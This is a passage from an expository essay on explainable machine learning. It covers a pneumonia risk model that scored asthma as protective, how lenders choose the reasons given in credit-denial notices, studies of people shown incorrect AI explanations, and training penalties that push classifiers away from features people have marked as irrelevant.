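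Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that health insurers could use a later version of the model as it stands, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under existing care, and asthma is a good reason to predict a lower risk for that purpose. The same reason is dangerous when a doctor is deciding whom to admit. Using the classifier for that decision would itself cause the distribution shift.

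The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients. They still rejected the networks because these might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression, which had also linked asthma to lower risk, because they could see and change the weight.

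Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It adds a separate score for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features:

- log-odds of death = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + … + scores for pairs of features

This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. Its score for asthma was again negative, as were its scores for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

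A doctor can repair the model by changing the asthma score. Suppose a patient's other features give log-odds of −2.1, and the hospital admits anyone whose risk of death is at least 10 percent. With invented values for the asthma score, the results would be:

| Asthma score | Log-odds | Predicted risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.4 | 8.3% | Send home |
| 0, the same as other patients | −2.1 | 10.9% | Admit |
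| +0.3, a doctor's estimate | −1.8 | 14.2% | Admit |

Inspecting the model shows that its asthma score has the wrong sign for this decision, but not what the right value is, because the data contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, gives asthma patients an average risk and calls this edit conservative because their true risk may be higher. The same model had other odd patterns, such as a 4.89 percent jump in predicted risk of death between the ages of 86 and 87, which could have led hospitals to send home patients only slightly younger than those they admitted.

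Caruana advises developers to leave suspect features in during training and edit their scores afterward, probably because a model trained without the asthma feature could learn the same pattern from a related one, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to recognize.

A model used to decide who goes home must therefore rely on reasons that still hold after the decision changes the patient's care. Somebody also has to find out what those reasons are before the hospital adopts the model, which is much easier with a faithful explanation. An explanation that listed only sensible signs of illness and left out asthma would have hidden the danger. The treating doctor might not need an explanation of each prediction if others had already found and removed the dangerous patterns.

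### Telling applicants why a lender refused them

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". This duty also covers some unfavorable changes to existing credit. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors it scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

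The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, clarified in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal. In April 2026 it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Neither the withdrawal nor the rule changed the official interpretation that requires accurate reasons.

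The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, but this works only if they give their real reasons. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of race and cite a short credit history. The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors in their records or improve their chances next time.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when the model is complex. It first combines related features into factors an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses a form of Shapley attribution to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

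Shanklin and colleagues show how this can fail an applicant. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Reduction if the applicant corrects only this factor |
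|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and credit checks. Suppose the lender would approve the loan if the applicant's log-odds fell by 3.5. Correcting either named factor wouldn't lower them enough, but correcting the figure for existing credit would. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

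Ranking factors by the reduction each would produce alone doesn't always work. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of it to either factor. Deletion tests had the same problem with the comment that contained two threats.

The reasons given in a notice also depend on the reference profile. The bank's researchers allow several profiles, but their illustration uses one set at a favorable level, the 75th percentile, on every factor. Suppose an applicant has a credit history of six years, applicants who barely qualify average five, and the favorable profile has 15. The notice might cite a short credit history, although six years already meets the usual standard for approval. Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. One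 of the regulation's example methods supports this, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

European law also gives some people a right to an explanation. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a mathematical formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the example above, the lender would tell the applicant that a lower figure for existing credit would have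 secured the loan. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest against the person's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which made it less clear when people could use the right in practice.

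Applicants who want to contest a decision need a faithful explanation above all, even when the reasons are bad. A foolish or illegal reason is grounds for a challenge, but the applicant cannot use it if the notice gives a respectable false reason instead.

### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people receive a correct prediction with a faulty explanation. They asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, after a test had divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. For each bird, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. Some received explanations in words, such as a description of the bird's belly and head. Others saw the three training photographs that the network represented most similarly to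 the bird.

The AI was right about six of the 12 birds. Three of its correct answers came with a correct explanation and three with an incorrect one, and the researchers split the six wrong answers the same way. A written explanation counted as incorrect if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs counted as incorrect if at least two showed other species.

The most relevant cases are those in which a participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. In these cases, non-experts shown incorrect photographs switched to the correct answer 26 percentage points less often. The difference for experts was 16 points, but it could more easily be due to chance. For non-experts who received written explanations, the difference was only 3 points.

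When the AI was wrong, good explanations made its mistake more convincing. Experts who had identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57 percent of the time when the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29 percent of the time when they saw three photographs of the species it had wrongly named.

People seem to have treated mismatched photographs as a warning, which is sensible. But the experimenters made the explanations correct equally often for right and wrong answers, so the warning contained no information, though it might in ordinary use. The AI was also much more accurate than it appeared in the experiment. It had correctly classified 1,609 of the 1,864 photographs from which the researchers chose.

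In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong explanations also affect what people learn. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of help, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct. Its incorrect explanations pointed to features that were visible in the picture but belonged to other styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

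| Help received (40 people each) | Correct with help | Correct afterward, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had help, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those with correct ones. They rejected about one correct answer in seven, compared with one in 13. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When the two groups later worked alone, their scores differed by 9 percentage points, or about half a building out of six, which was not statistically significant. People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as the advice-only group, and better than they had done at the start. However, their descriptions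 of the styles were significantly worse than that group's.

In a study of logic puzzles, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people even when the accompanying advice was accurate. They call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

These experiments don't directly show that faithfulness matters, because they varied whether an explanation fitted the answer or the facts. The mismatched bird photographs came from the network's own measure of similarity, so they may have reflected fairly accurately how the network represented the bird. In the architecture experiment, a language model wrote both kinds of explanation on instruction, so even the correct ones may not have given its real reasons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that it hasn't established whether more faithful explanations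 help people understand a model. In some studies that compared explanation methods, people understood the model less well when given more faithful explanations, possibly because those were more complicated.

Real explanations may also make little difference to professionals. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three fraud analysts review real online purchases, 500 for each kind of help. The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the seller lost because of the analysts' mistakes.

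| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| The same, with real explanations (three methods) | 9.7 to 11.6% | 58 to 67 seconds |
| The same, with randomly chosen features as the explanation | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| The same, with irrelevant features as the explanation | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

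The researchers found no evidence that the real explanations helped. An earlier study with the same analysts had reported a benefit, but half the purchases in it were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in the newer study, and it treated all mistakes as equally costly. The newer study is more realistic, but it depends on only three people, who saw the kinds of help in a fixed order. Its results count against showing these explanations to fraud analysts, but they don't show whether the same explanations would help a developer find a fault in the model.

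People who want to learn a subject need explanations that are true of the subject, but these don't have to be faithful to the classifier's reasons. A good account of Art Deco would teach a student something even if the classifier had recognized the building from the color of the sky. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, however, needs an explanation that looks different when the classifier is relying on something it shouldn't. If the program attaches a textbook account of Art Deco to every building it calls Art Deco, the account will make its right and wrong answers equally persuasive.

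### Training a classifier to ignore a feature

Developers who expect a distribution shift can try to change a classifier's reasons before it happens. Ross and colleagues did this by penalizing a network during training for being sensitive to features that people had marked as irrelevant. Training minimizes this total:

- loss = Σ −y log(ŷ) + λ₁ Σ (A × ∂[Σ log(ŷ)] / ∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first part rewards right answers. It sums over every training example and label, where y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability that the network gives to the label. The second part rewards right reasons. It sums over every feature x of every example, where A is 1 if somebody has marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The fraction measures how much a small change in the feature would alter the sum of the log probabilities over the labels. The third part is a common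 penalty on large values of the network's parameters, θ. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much the second and third parts count.

Suppose a comment breaks the rules, a logistic regression gives that label a probability of 0.9, and a developer has marked the "@" in the comment as irrelevant. If the "@" has weight w, the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to the "@" input is w × (1 − 2 × 0.9), or −0.8w. The loss penalizes the square of this gradient, which is 2.56 for a weight of 2 and 0.16 for a weight of 0.5. The part of the loss that measures prediction error is 0.11 in both cases. The program can therefore reduce its loss by relying less on the "@" and more on other words that lead to the same probability.

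In the experiment with handwritten digits and misleading grey patches, the network scored 55 percent on the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, its accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same level as when it was trained and tested without patches. Marking features doesn't always take much work. In the experiment with tiny colored images, the researchers could make the network switch rules by marking 50 images, or 0.2 percent of the data, as long as it saw some of them at every step of training.

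Developers would normally choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on images held back from training, but those images contain the same misleading patches. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

The method also works only as well as its measure of sensitivity. A network's output might stay the same under small changes in a patch's shade but change completely if the patch went from black to white. Such a network could avoid the penalty and keep using the patch. Marking is difficult when individual features mean little to people, as with most pixels.

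When nobody knows what to mark, developers can train one network, mark the features it was most sensitive to, and train another that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different features. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, though later networks sometimes returned to the patches. An expert then has to choose among the networks, using explanations of what each relies on. Faithful explanations are therefore useful to the developer, even if the people who use the classifier never see them.

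The digits are a favorable case because the experimenters had planted the patches and could mark them exactly. The biography classifier adds support from ordinary text. It predicted professions much better after researchers removed its gender features, though there too people could recognize the unwanted feature.

A different penalty had a worse result. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which human rights violations applicants in European court cases had alleged. They added a penalty intended to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent different groups are. It did not reduce the differences in predictions between groups, and accuracy stayed the same. But in all five repetitions of the training, the words that a feature attribution ranked highest became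 less sufficient to reproduce the predictions.

A control penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the change wasn't specific to stereotypes. This shows that training can change a model's explanations without changing the behavior that the developers wanted to fix. The penalty on marked features works differently, so the result isn't direct evidence against it. Developers should still test the behavior directly, for example on digits with randomly shaded patches, and not assume that a different explanation means a better classifier.

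### Whose reasons count as right

People don't always agree on which features to mark. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) collected rationales from six groups of people, balanced by age and ethnicity, for texts in three datasets on sentiment and common-sense reasoning. The groups differed systematically in the words they chose. Rationales from 16 language models tended to agree best with those of older annotators, white annotators or both. Larger models agreed less well with people, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

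Two groups can choose different phrases without either being mistaken. If a comment contains two threats, one person may highlight "find where you live" and another "hurt you", and either phrase is a good reason to flag it. Agreement with people measures how plausible a model's rationale is, so a low score doesn't prove that the model's reasons are bad or will fail on new data.

The disagreement matters more when developers train classifiers to match human rationales. Training a classifier to match one group's choices could penalize it for using other people's good reasons. Marking only what is irrelevant, as Ross and colleagues did, should avoid some of these disputes. People who would highlight different threats can still agree that a grey patch or a copyright tag should not affect the prediction. They may not agree about a word that one group uses as an insult and another as a friendly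 greeting. Marking the word as irrelevant could make the classifier miss real insults, while leaving it unmarked could make it flag greetings between friends.
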